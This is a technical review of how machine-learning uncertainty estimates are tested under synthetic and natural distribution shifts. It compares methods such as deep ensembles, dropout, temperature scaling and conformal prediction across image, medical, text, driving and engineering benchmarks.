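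ImageNet-C measures only accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues extended the approach to uncertainty by comparing seven methods. Four are plain softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks. The fifth, stochastic variational inference (SVI), learns a bell-shaped distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from these distributions. The other two save computation by applying dropout or SVI only to the last layer.

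"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" begins with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images were rotated or slid sideways, with pixels that left one edge reappearing at the other. Accuracy fell at a similar rate for every method, but the Brier scores diverged. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) was the least accurate method on unaltered digits but had by far the best Brier score once the shift was large. Temperature scaling did worse than nearly every method except plain softmax.

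The tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, which makes 80 altered test sets for each dataset. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across those 80.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
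| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling performs reasonably well on the median CIFAR-10 corruption but falls behind ensembles on harsher ones. Heavy blur causes more errors, so the model would need a higher temperature than the one fitted to clean images. The members of an ensemble tend to disagree more on blurred images, which lowers their averaged confidence without refitting.

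An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might have explained its better results. Ovadia and colleagues therefore doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shift. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that larger ensembles helped, but five networks gave most of the gain.

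ECE makes dropout look better than it is on ImageNet. Dropout's median ECE was less than half that of plain softmax, but its median Brier score, summed over the classes, was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733).

The comparison also included a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements. Here the shift replaced entries such as category codes with random ones, to imitate codes that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling now did worse than no correction, with a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385. Ensembles did best until about 60% of the entries were random, after which dropout did better.

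### What later work kept and revised

Later studies, including Minderer and colleagues', have confirmed that good calibration on ordinary test data does not ensure good calibration under shift. The ranking of methods has held up less well.

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) rescored the published predictions from the 2019 comparison by coverage, which is how often a set of labels contains the right one. For each image they took the smallest set of labels whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. On CIFAR-10 photographs shifted sideways, temperature scaling and ensembles both kept at least 95% coverage at every distance. Temperature scaling needed the largest sets of any method, while ensembles needed the smallest among the methods that reached 95%. For a user who only needs the set to contain the right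 label, temperature scaling therefore looks better than it does in the ECE table.

A sharper disagreement comes from medical imaging. In *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) trained networks to outline the hippocampus in brain MRI scans, then rotated the test scans. An ensemble of 20 networks was worse calibrated than dropout on all three calibration metrics and remained confident on rotated scans. Its members made highly correlated predictions, so their average showed little uncertainty. A method that collects 20 networks at intervals from one long training run did best on two of the three metrics, although its outlines were less accurate. The study used 25 test scans and one training recipe, so it is weak evidence against ensembles in general, but it shows that separate training runs do not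 always produce the disagreement that ensembles depend on.

### How the practice spread

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (Xia, Han and Mascolo, 2022) adapted the test to recordings of coughs, breathing and heartbeats. Its five transformations imitate recording faults: sensor noise, a television in the background, an overloaded microphone, gaps in transmission and a low sampling rate. All five uncertainty methods failed as the shift grew, though ensembles did slightly better. On the cough task, detecting COVID-19, most methods gave more certain predictions at every strength of one type of shift, while their accuracy fell. On the breathing task, uncertainty estimates from the two best methods separated altered recordings from originals less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

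Sensor noise also made most of the cough classifiers predict "negative" more often. Xia and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so accuracy fell. They point out that the same noise would have raised accuracy in a mostly healthy population.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) added mild or strong noise and blur to images of the retina to test a network that traces blood vessels. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct tracing and is 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.764 on clean images to 0.517 under mild corruption and 0.186 under strong corruption. Maganti also tried a rule that refers each image's most uncertain pixels to a person. On clean images, the error rate among the remaining pixels was 45.6% lower than among all pixels. This reduction shrank to 7.9% under mild corruption, little better than referring pixels at random,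 but rose to 25.0% under strong corruption. Two strengths and 20 test images are too few to tell whether that rise is real.

Researchers also test on altered data when they are studying something other than uncertainty. *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* (Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) examines networks trained at many sites without pooling the data. It applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to photographs of faces, and overlays threads, dirt or blood cells on microscope slides of prostate tissue. Work on performance estimation from October 2026 still uses fixed rotation angles and intensity offsets.

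| Test data | Transformation | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital effects | levels 1 to 5 |
| Handwritten digits | rotation | 15° to 180° in steps of 15° |
| Brain scans | rotation | 10° to 90° in steps of 10° |
| Body sounds and heart signals | added noise | signal-to-noise ratio of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 decibels |
| Body sounds and heart signals | blanked segments | 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of the signal |
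| Body sounds and heart signals | clipped peaks | at 80%, 60%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the maximum |
| Retinal images | noise and blur together | "mild" and "strong" |
| Tissue slides | overlaid threads, dirt or cells | any share of the image |

None of these studies bases the strength of its transformations on measurements of how much scanners, microphones or cameras vary in use. Some of the transformations are also hard to match to a cause. Javanbakhat and colleagues justify rotation by noting that medical images, such as images of cells, can lack a fixed orientation, but a brain scan has a top and a bottom.

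### The case for artificial shifts

Researchers test on altered data mainly because it needs no new labels. Corrupting ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs produces 3.75 million test images that keep their original labels. In medicine, where a label may require an expert or a laboratory test, reusing labels saves much more work.

Researchers can also control how strongly they alter the data. By brightening images in steps, they can plot a curve that shows where calibration starts to fail, whereas data from a new hospital give only one result. If only the brightness changed, it must have caused the failure. The cause is harder to isolate at a new hospital, where the scanner, the patients and the labelers' habits may all differ at once. Finally, anyone with the test set and the code can repeat the experiment, while privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing their data.

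Researchers also often have no alternative to artificial data. Singh, Singh and Dhelim (2026), in *Multi-objective Big Bang Big Crunch framework*, wanted to know how well a rice disease detector would work on new farms and in new seasons, but used artificial data because their public dataset "does not expose clean multi-site or multi-season labels". Xia and colleagues likewise promote their evaluation as working "without requiring the collection of new datasets".

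Singh and colleagues tested their detector on random numbers instead of new photographs from a rice field. Their classifier works on 1,280 numbers that another network computes from each photograph. To make unfamiliar inputs, they drew each number at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training data. These inputs don't correspond to any photograph, and they don't preserve the relations between the 1,280 numbers. The detector's uncertainty separated them from real inputs with an AUROC of about 0.89. Leaves from a new season may well be harder to detect, because they probably resemble the training data much more than random numbers do. If so, the test isn't the "conservative stress test" that Singh and colleagues call it, since that would require real changes to be easier to detect.

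### When the old label no longer fits

Researchers can reuse the original labels only if the transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. A network that confidently predicts 9 has read the image as a person would, but the test still uses the label 6 and counts a confident error. A 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down. Kompa and colleagues found that coverage on rotated digits started to rise again after about 120°, while the predicted sets of labels became smaller, and they suspect that these symmetries are the cause. A plot of results against rotation angle therefore does not show the effect of a steadily growing shift.

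Severe corruption causes a related problem, because accuracy stops being informative about the network once blur has removed every trace of the object. The label is still correct, but nobody could work it out from the image, so the best possible estimate spreads its probability over all the classes. Calibration is still informative, because a network should not remain 90% confident about such an image.

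### Shifts that the model has already met

Developers routinely rotate, crop and brighten training images to make networks more robust, so a test may repeat changes the network saw in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit cropping during training and acknowledge that it overlaps with the sliding images in one of their tests. The 2019 comparison has the same overlap, because Ovadia and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on random crops that moved the picture by up to four pixels, and the first step of the sliding test on CIFAR-10 is also four pixels. Maganti's network trained on images rotated by up to 15° and with altered brightness and contrast, so mildly rotated or brightened test images would have differed little from its training images.

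An uncertainty method may already use the transformations it is tested on. One of Maganti's methods runs the network on six versions of each image (the original, two mirror images and rotations by 90°, 180° and 270°), reverses the transformations on the outputs and uses their variance as the uncertainty. Rotating the input by 180° produces the same six versions in a different order, so the average and variance are the same as before, only rotated by 180°, however badly the network handles upside-down images. A benchmark that used this rotation would give the method a perfect score for robustness.

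Novelty is even harder to guarantee for networks trained on images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large web collection used for training, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather and digital effects of ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to those effects. Their replacement test uses six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Scores varied more between models on this test, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points compared with about 10 on other common tests. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

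This remedy makes the test less realistic. ImageNet-C was meant to contain corruptions that are common in camera images, and Li and colleagues conclude that the training data of web-trained models probably already includes all the realistic ones. If so, a distortion that is new to such a model is unlikely to occur in use.

### What a given strength means

Level 5 of one transformation can be far more severe than level 5 of another. In Xia and colleagues' test, the strongest setting for missing segments blanks 80% of a recording, while the strongest setting for a low sampling rate drops 10% of its data points. An average over both mostly measures how well the network handles missing segments. Verbal labels can be misleading too. The shift Maganti calls "mild" lowered the network's Dice score by 25 points, whereas moving to two other collections of retinal images lowered it by about 6.5.

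Li and colleagues instead set the strength of each distortion by difficulty, raising it until either people or a particular network did no better than chance at the top level. This makes the levels comparable in difficulty, but they depend on the abilities of that network and those people, and they do not reflect how often such conditions occur.

The range of corruption strengths tested can determine which method looks best. In the advertising test, ensembles would have looked best throughout if testing had stopped at 50% random entries, whereas testing only from 70% upwards would have favored dropout. To choose between them, an advertiser would need to know how many codes change in a typical month, information the benchmark cannot provide.

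### Causes and repeat experiments

Researchers can easily lose control over which corruption they are testing. Maganti's mild shift combines noise with blur, and the strong one also cuts the resolution to a quarter, so nobody can tell which change made the referral rule fail. ImageNet-C has a small flaw of the same kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved its images as JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage.

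To repeat a test, researchers need an exact record of how the images were transformed. Javanbakhat and colleagues' paper describes one shift as added noise in the text, but its figures show blur measured in pixels. The text also lists nine rotation angles but gives the number of test sets as seven. Published code would resolve such discrepancies, and a benchmark with fixed image files avoids them.

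Testing on altered images also adds computation. Eighty altered copies of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images make 800,000 inputs. The dropout networks in the 2019 comparison processed each input 128 times, for about 102 million passes through the network.

### One fogged lens, thousands of frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a separate fog cloud for each photograph, but a camera with a fogged lens has the same fog in every frame. At 30 frames a second, that produces 18,000 images with the same fog in ten minutes. Suppose a network fails on one fog in ten. If the fog changed with every frame, the errors would be scattered across each ten-minute drive. With the same fog throughout a drive, the network would work on nine drives out of ten and be wrong for all ten minutes of the other. The benchmark reports only the average error rate, which is 10% in both cases.

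Treating frames as independent can also make the test too hard. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who say that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because the model has no prior knowledge of a corruption "even if it encounters the same corruption multiple times". A system that detected fog in the first second could adjust its image processing in the next.

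Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which uses image sequences. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, and in most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before. The score counts how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames, which is useful for video. But each sequence comes from a single photograph, and the score doesn't test whether the uncertainty estimates are right, because it leaves out the predicted probabilities, partly to allow for differences in calibration between networks.

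### What a stress test can settle

Defenders of the practice reply that people should read these results as stress tests, not as forecasts of performance in the field. Li and colleagues call their distortions "a proxy for unseen challenges". Hendrycks and Dietterich go further and claim that progress on ImageNet-C should indicate general gains in robustness.

Tests on altered data are convincing when a method fails. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a temperature fitted on clean images stays valid under shift, and Ovadia and colleagues found many, some of them under modest blur or noise that any camera might produce. A pass proves much less, since a network can pass tests on 80 corruptions and fail on the next one.

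A hospital choosing a method needs a ranking, but the stress tests produce different ones. SVI did best on rotated digits, ensembles on corrupted photographs, and dropout on heavily randomised advertising data. A new scanner would change the hospital's data in a different way, and testing whether any of these rankings would hold for it requires data collected before and after real changes.

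## Whether results on artificial shifts hold for real ones

The difference between natural and synthetic shifts is less clear than it sounds. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images.

### Real records, chosen differences

Many test sets contain only real records, but a researcher created the shift by choosing which ones to withhold from training. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images. The training images showed hearts at the end of a contraction, and the test images showed them just before one, when the ventricle is fuller. The images are real, but a hospital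 is unlikely to train a model only on contracted hearts and then use it on relaxed ones.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of re-splitting into a general method for road traffic data. One function gives every scene a value, such as how much danger it poses to the self-driving car. A second withholds the scenes at one end of the range, such as the most dangerous 15%, and the model trains on the rest. One of the paper's three benchmarks counts as an artificial shift under Taori and colleagues' distinction, because it also deletes irrelevant road users from the withheld scenes.

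Re-splitting keeps some of the control that makes synthetic shifts attractive, since the format and quality of the data stay the same. How relevant the result is to live use depends on the variable used to split the data. Splitting by date or scanner is realistic for a hospital, which will certainly have to handle later data and new scanners.

### How researchers built WILDS and Shifts

Much of the evidence on natural shifts comes from two public collections. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets from practical applications. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) contains three large tasks, with data mainly from the technology company Yandex's services. The table shows eight of the splits.

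| Collection | Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | some camera locations | new locations |
| WILDS | classify land use from satellite images | some years | other years |
| WILDS | identify the genetic treatment of cells | some laboratory batches | other batches |
| WILDS | predict the stars in a product review | some reviewers | other reviewers |
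| WILDS | estimate wealth from satellite images | some African countries | other African countries |
| Shifts | forecast temperature and precipitation | tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | snowy and polar climates, mid-May to early July |
| Shifts | translate English into Russian | mostly news and parliamentary text | Reddit posts |
| Shifts | predict the paths of vehicles | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and wet weather |

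Researchers had usually tested robustness by measuring how much accuracy fell on shifted data, and uncertainty estimates by how well they separated shifted inputs from ordinary ones. Malinin and colleagues object to testing the two separately, because a model may handle a shifted input well, in which case low uncertainty is correct, and may fail on a rare input that isn't shifted, which should get high uncertainty.

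They therefore score both at once with an error-retention curve, which plots the average error as an expert replaces predictions with the true values one by one, starting with the most uncertain. Suppose a model's predictions of four hospital stays are wrong by 8, 3, 1 and 0 days, an average of 3. If the model's uncertainty ranks the predictions from worst to best, the average error falls to 1, then 0.25, then 0. If the ranking is reversed, the average stays at 3 after the first replacement, then falls to 2.75, 2 and finally 0. The area under the curve shrinks when the predictions improve or when the uncertainty ranks them better.

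In the driving task, an ensemble's uncertainty was good at finding bad predictions, wherever they occurred, though it was almost useless for separating the shifted scenes from the Moscow ones. On that separation, which is the older test, its AUROC was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. The predicted paths were off by 1.08 metres on average, so ranking them in random order would give an area of about 0.54 under the error-retention curve. Ranking them by uncertainty reduced it to 0.26.

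Similarly, in the weather task, disagreement within an ensemble was best at recognizing records from unfamiliar climates, but total uncertainty was best at finding bad forecasts. With a joint score, a user can't tell from the area alone whether a model makes small errors or assigns higher uncertainty to its larger ones. In the hospital-stay example, a model with errors half as large and random uncertainty would have an area of 0.75, close to the 0.69 of the model with the perfect order.

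### Does resistance to corruption predict resistance to real change?

Taori and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of artificial and real shifts, using 204 image classifiers trained for ImageNet or on larger collections. They measured accuracy, not uncertainty, and all the classifiers date from 2020 or earlier.

Accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness because better classifiers tend to do better everywhere. A model that falls from 80% to 75% has lost less than one that falls from 90% to 76%, although it ends up less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

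ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. They estimated β from 78 models with no special training for robustness.

The paper's main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that a team including Benjamin Recht, one of the paper's authors, had collected to reproduce ImageNet's test set. The correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to fool a classifier, it was −0.05. Several models that resisted corruptions well had no advantage on ImageNetV2.

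Standard accuracy, by contrast, predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among the ordinary models. Someone choosing among them for the new photographs could have ignored the corruption scores and picked the one with the highest standard accuracy. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped beyond that, but even in the best case it only reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

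The weak correlation is for an average over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and blur were more predictive than most, although training on brightened or blurred images did not make models robust to the new datasets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) proposes a method for selecting predictive corruptions and reports that its selections predict natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks do. A synthetic test might therefore substitute for data from natural shifts, but checking it first would require that same data for the relevant kind of shift.

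### Prediction intervals on real images

Gustafsson and colleagues compared ten uncertainty methods on predicting a number from a small image. They adjusted each method's prediction intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set, then measured coverage on test data. Without a shift, the five methods that always answer stayed close to 90%.

On six real datasets, none of the five reached 90% coverage. Coverage was 82% to 89% for wealth in other African countries and for brain tumours, 60% to 80% for the ventricle, and mostly 55% to 70% for tissue slides from another institution. The brain scans were split randomly by patient, so coverage can fall a few points short even without a new hospital or scanner.

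The remaining five methods can decline to answer. One of them refuses an image if the model's internal representation of it lies in a region with few training examples. On computer-generated test images of cells, with cell counts that never occurred in training, this rule raised coverage from about 54% to 89% by refusing nearly half the images. On the real heart images, it refused 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Someone who tested only on the generated images would have wrongly concluded that the rule solved the problem. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the results differed.

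### The ranking of methods on WILDS

Deep ensembles were the most reliable method in the corruption tests of 2019. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested them and a range of newer methods on six WILDS datasets. On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate than single models and usually better calibrated.

The advantage of ensembles disappeared on product reviews and online comments. Both tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and every member of an ensemble started from those same weights. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members therefore ended up nearly identical and made similar predictions. Versions of variational inference were the most accurate methods on text, although most versions had been clearly worse than the other methods on the cell images.

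Seligmann and colleagues also removed the absolute value from the expected calibration error, so that overconfidence gives a negative number and underconfidence a positive one. With this signed error, they found that combining models mostly just lowers their confidence. This helps when the single models are overconfident, but it made some well-calibrated models underconfident. An ensemble's apparent advantage therefore depends partly on how overconfident the other models are on the test data.

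Temperature scaling did better on WILDS than its results on corrupted photographs suggested. *Laplace Redux* (2021) tested the Laplace method, which fits a bell curve around a trained network's weights, on five WILDS datasets. It found the method competitive with both temperature scaling and ensembles on the shifted data, so those two probably differed only modestly.

Some failures on new data come from the network's design rather than from the change in the data. WILDS also contains tissue images from different hospitals, and Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the loss of accuracy on them to batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals. They left this dataset out of their main comparison.

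### A new medical centre

In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find breast cancer in lymph node images from the Netherlands and tested them on images from Sweden. Accuracy was 91.4% on the Dutch test images and 91.8% on the Swedish ones, but the uncertainty estimates were worse at identifying errors on the Swedish images. The AUROC for identifying errors fell from 0.798 to 0.779 for plain softmax and from 0.828 to 0.769 for disagreement within an ensemble, which was the best measure on the Dutch images but worse than plain softmax on the Swedish ones.

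That reversal should be treated with some caution because at least one of the study's AUROCs on the Swedish data is probably wrong. Two of the measures, the entropy of the ensemble's average probability and a simpler formula based on that probability's distance from 0.5, must rank images in the same order when there are only two classes, so their AUROCs should be identical. They are identical on the Dutch data, but on the Swedish data they are 0.766 and 0.791.

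The type of cancer mattered much more than the country. Within the Swedish data, an ensemble's uncertainty picked out errors with an AUROC of 0.842 for the common ductal type and 0.678 for the rarer lobular type, a gap that a hospital would have missed if it had checked only its overall average.

### Three degrees of shift in engineering data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) replaces the severity levels of the corruption benchmarks with steps along a physical variable. It compares 12 methods on seven public datasets, with targets that include concrete strength, power plant output, the remaining life of jet engines and the carbon monoxide level at an Italian roadside.

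The lowest step is an ordinary random split. The middle step, soft shift, assigns each record to the training side with probability σ(−1.5z), where σ is the logistic function and z is the physical variable in standard deviations from its mean. A power-plant record from an hour one standard deviation cooler than average has an 82% chance of being assigned to the training side, and a record from an hour one standard deviation warmer has an 18% chance. Both sides still span the full range of temperatures.

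Hard shift removes the overlap between training and test inputs in all but two of the datasets. The models train on concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete, or train on the coolest 75% of hours and are tested on the hottest 25%. In the other two datasets, the inputs overlap but their relation to the target changes. The jet engines develop a type of fault that was absent from the training data, and the roadside sensor is calibrated from spring to autumn and tested in winter.

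Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training-side data only, as an engineer would have to before installation, and set them to produce 95% intervals. The table shows averages over the seven datasets, with interval widths given as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
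| Variational Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
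| Conformal, quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (answered cases only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

On the random split, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return an answer had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only slightly, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was a further 0.05 to 0.10 lower.

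The methods fail under hard shift for different reasons. Decision trees predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. In the heating dataset, they learned a demand of 22.8 units for the most heavily glazed training buildings. They predicted the same for buildings with even more glass, which needed 25.4, and their intervals covered 2% to 4% of those cases. Gaussian processes, which model a function directly and become less certain away from the data, got their higher coverage from very wide intervals. With default settings, one Gaussian process covered every case in the ship turbine dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the target.

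Deep ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but the intervals were too narrow throughout. The ensembles would therefore have done well on a test of selective prediction but failed a test of coverage.

Lawal and colleagues ranked the methods by a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. Under hard shift, no method had the best score on more than two datasets, and a statistical test detected no consistent differences in rank (p = 0.63). It also detected none on the random split (p = 0.23) or under soft shift (p = 0.24). The study shows that an engineer could not have relied on any ranking of the methods, but the test is weak with only seven datasets, so the study does not show that hard shift disrupted an existing ranking.

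Improvements from tuning on the validation data also correlated with improvements on test data from the random split (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). One choice of settings for the conformal Gaussian process made its score 419% worse on the ship turbine data and 60% better on the heating data.

The roadside sensor is the only case of real use over time. On held-out hours from before December, the intervals from every method that Lawal and colleagues tracked month by month covered 93% to 97% of hours. In each month from December to March, a Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% and conformal quantile trees covered 86% to 93%. There was no sign of this drop in the earlier data.

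The study has no corrupted data for comparison, its networks have only two hidden layers, and three of its datasets come from simulators. It is better evidence about what happens beyond the range of the training data than about large modern networks.

### Why weighted conformal prediction abstains

Weighted conformal prediction is meant to restore the conformal guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. The weight of an input x is w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), its probability density in the new data divided by its density in the old. For a 95% interval, the method finds the smallest error size such that cases with errors no larger than that hold at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the new case's own weight, and since its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite.

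Suppose 100 calibration cases each have a weight of 1. If a new case also has a weight of 1, it makes up 1% of the total weight, and the interval is finite. If it has a weight of 6, it makes up 5.7%. The calibration cases then hold less than 95% of the total, so no finite error size is large enough and the interval becomes infinite. Lawal and colleagues count this as abstaining.

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay outside the old range. Abstaining is the right response there, since the calibration data hold no information about errors outside that range. It isn't a perfect safeguard, because on the concrete dataset the method still answered 3% of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those.

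Under soft shift, the method abstains because uneven weights leave only a few calibration cases with much influence. Even with equal weights, a 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases. In the yacht dataset, the weighted sample was equivalent to about seven equally weighted cases, and the method abstained 76% of the time. Lawal and colleagues knew the true weights for six datasets because they had created the shift. Using the true weights did not reduce abstentions, which were 28% with the true weights and 26% with estimated ones.

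The weights depend only on the inputs, so they can't correct for a change in the relation between input and outcome. The method answered 32% of the roadside sensor's winter cases and covered the true outcome in 95% of those, but this was luck, because the method didn't guarantee that coverage.

### Driving data split three ways

Navarro and colleagues trained four established path predictors and a deliberately simple one on about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data. Only one of their metrics, BrierFDE, depends on the model's confidence. It adds (1 − p)² to the distance in metres between the vehicle's true endpoint and the nearest of six predicted endpoints, where p is the probability the model gave to that prediction. On a random split, BrierFDE was on average 0.4% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. It was 20% higher on crowded scenes with the irrelevant road users deleted,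 9% higher on dangerous scenes and 11% higher on unfamiliar road layouts.

The ranking of the models by this error was fairly stable. The Wayformer model was best on the random split and on all three shifts, the simple model was always last, and only second and third place switched. But when Navarro and colleagues ranked the models by how well they maintained their own performance under shift, the order was nearly the reverse of their ranking by quality. The simple model came first because its performance was already poor and had little room to fall.

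BrierFDE is a weak test of uncertainty estimates because its distance term is much larger than its confidence penalty. The model AutoBot has a penalty of about 0.694 in every setting, which is (1 − 1/6)², the value for a model that gives each of its six paths the same probability. AutoBot's confidence evidently carried no information, yet the model still came second on two of the four splits.

### Which findings carry over

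Uncertainty estimates get worse under shift on real data as well as on corrupted images. This happens with satellite images, tissue slides, and data from roadside sensors and power plants, and it affects methods with and without a formal guarantee.

The size of the failure on artificial shifts does not predict its size on real ones. Moving to a new medical centre lowered AUROC by a few hundredths, while hard shift reduced the coverage of some methods to zero. No severity level in the corruption benchmarks corresponds to either result.

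Models ranked by accuracy or error often keep their order under a natural shift, as they did for photographs and driving. Rankings of uncertainty methods are much less dependable, since ensembles lost their lead on text and no method led consistently in engineering. A hospital therefore has to rank the methods on images from before and after a change that happened there.

### What natural-shift collections cannot settle

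There are few collections of real shifts, and each shift in them is a single event. Moscow to Tel Aviv is one change of city, so even a large number of scenes can't show how much the result would vary across other changes of city. The weather data in Shifts cover a single year, so researchers can't tell from them whether that year's summer was ordinary or unusual.

The collections are also fixed, while scanners, slang and traffic keep changing. Once a test set is public, developers can compare one method after another on it and keep what works, until they know the shift in advance.

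Large pretrained models may also have been trained on the test data. The Reddit posts in Shifts and the product reviews in WILDS came from public websites, so a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on them too. Reviewers who are absent from the benchmark's training set would then not be new to the model, and outsiders usually can't check this. A hospital's unpublished images avoid this problem, but other researchers can't repeat the test without access to them.

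## Shared benchmarks and what they leave undecided

Shared benchmarks are meant to make results comparable, but the field uses several related terms loosely. A dataset is a collection of inputs, usually with labels, such as ImageNet-C. A software library is code for building models and computing scores, and its users choose the data and the scores. A benchmark combines fixed data with a task and at least one score. An evaluation protocol adds the remaining rules, such as which data a team may use for tuning and how many times it must repeat training. A protocol becomes a standard once people other than its authors agree to follow it and can reject results that break its rules.

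Two teams can use the same benchmark under different protocols. Both might report calibration error on ImageNet-C, for example, after one team fitted its temperature on clean photographs and the other on corrupted ones. Their numbers would look comparable, but only the first team's would measure how well calibration carries over from clean to corrupted images.

### The claim that no standard exists

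In their 2021 survey, Gawlikowski and colleagues wrote that uncertainty methods still lacked "a clear standardized protocol of tests." Experimental details differed from paper to paper, and researchers tended to compare new methods with closely related ones. For instance, they compared Bayesian networks mostly with variational inference, and single-pass methods with other distance-based methods. Gawlikowski and colleagues called on conferences and journals to encourage a common protocol, and wanted it to cover worst cases, such as a confident but wrong reading of a traffic light.

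*Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers test uncertainty estimates in different ways because they haven't agreed on what the estimates should be good for. It lists eight influential papers that differ in their data and tasks. For example, Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration, while the Shifts team tested how well uncertainty picks out cases for an expert. The paper proposes testing five uses: passing difficult cases to an expert, finding a model's errors, recognizing unfamiliar records, noticing that a whole batch of data has shifted, and predicting how far accuracy has dropped.

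They tested all five on seven tabular datasets with yes/no outcomes and found no clear advantage for advanced methods over simple ones. In an ensemble of ten networks, plain confidence and total uncertainty both detected errors with an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.748 for disagreement between the members. For recognizing unfamiliar records, the best uncertainty score reached 0.579, while a crude measure, the average distance to the ten nearest training records with the same label, reached 0.639.

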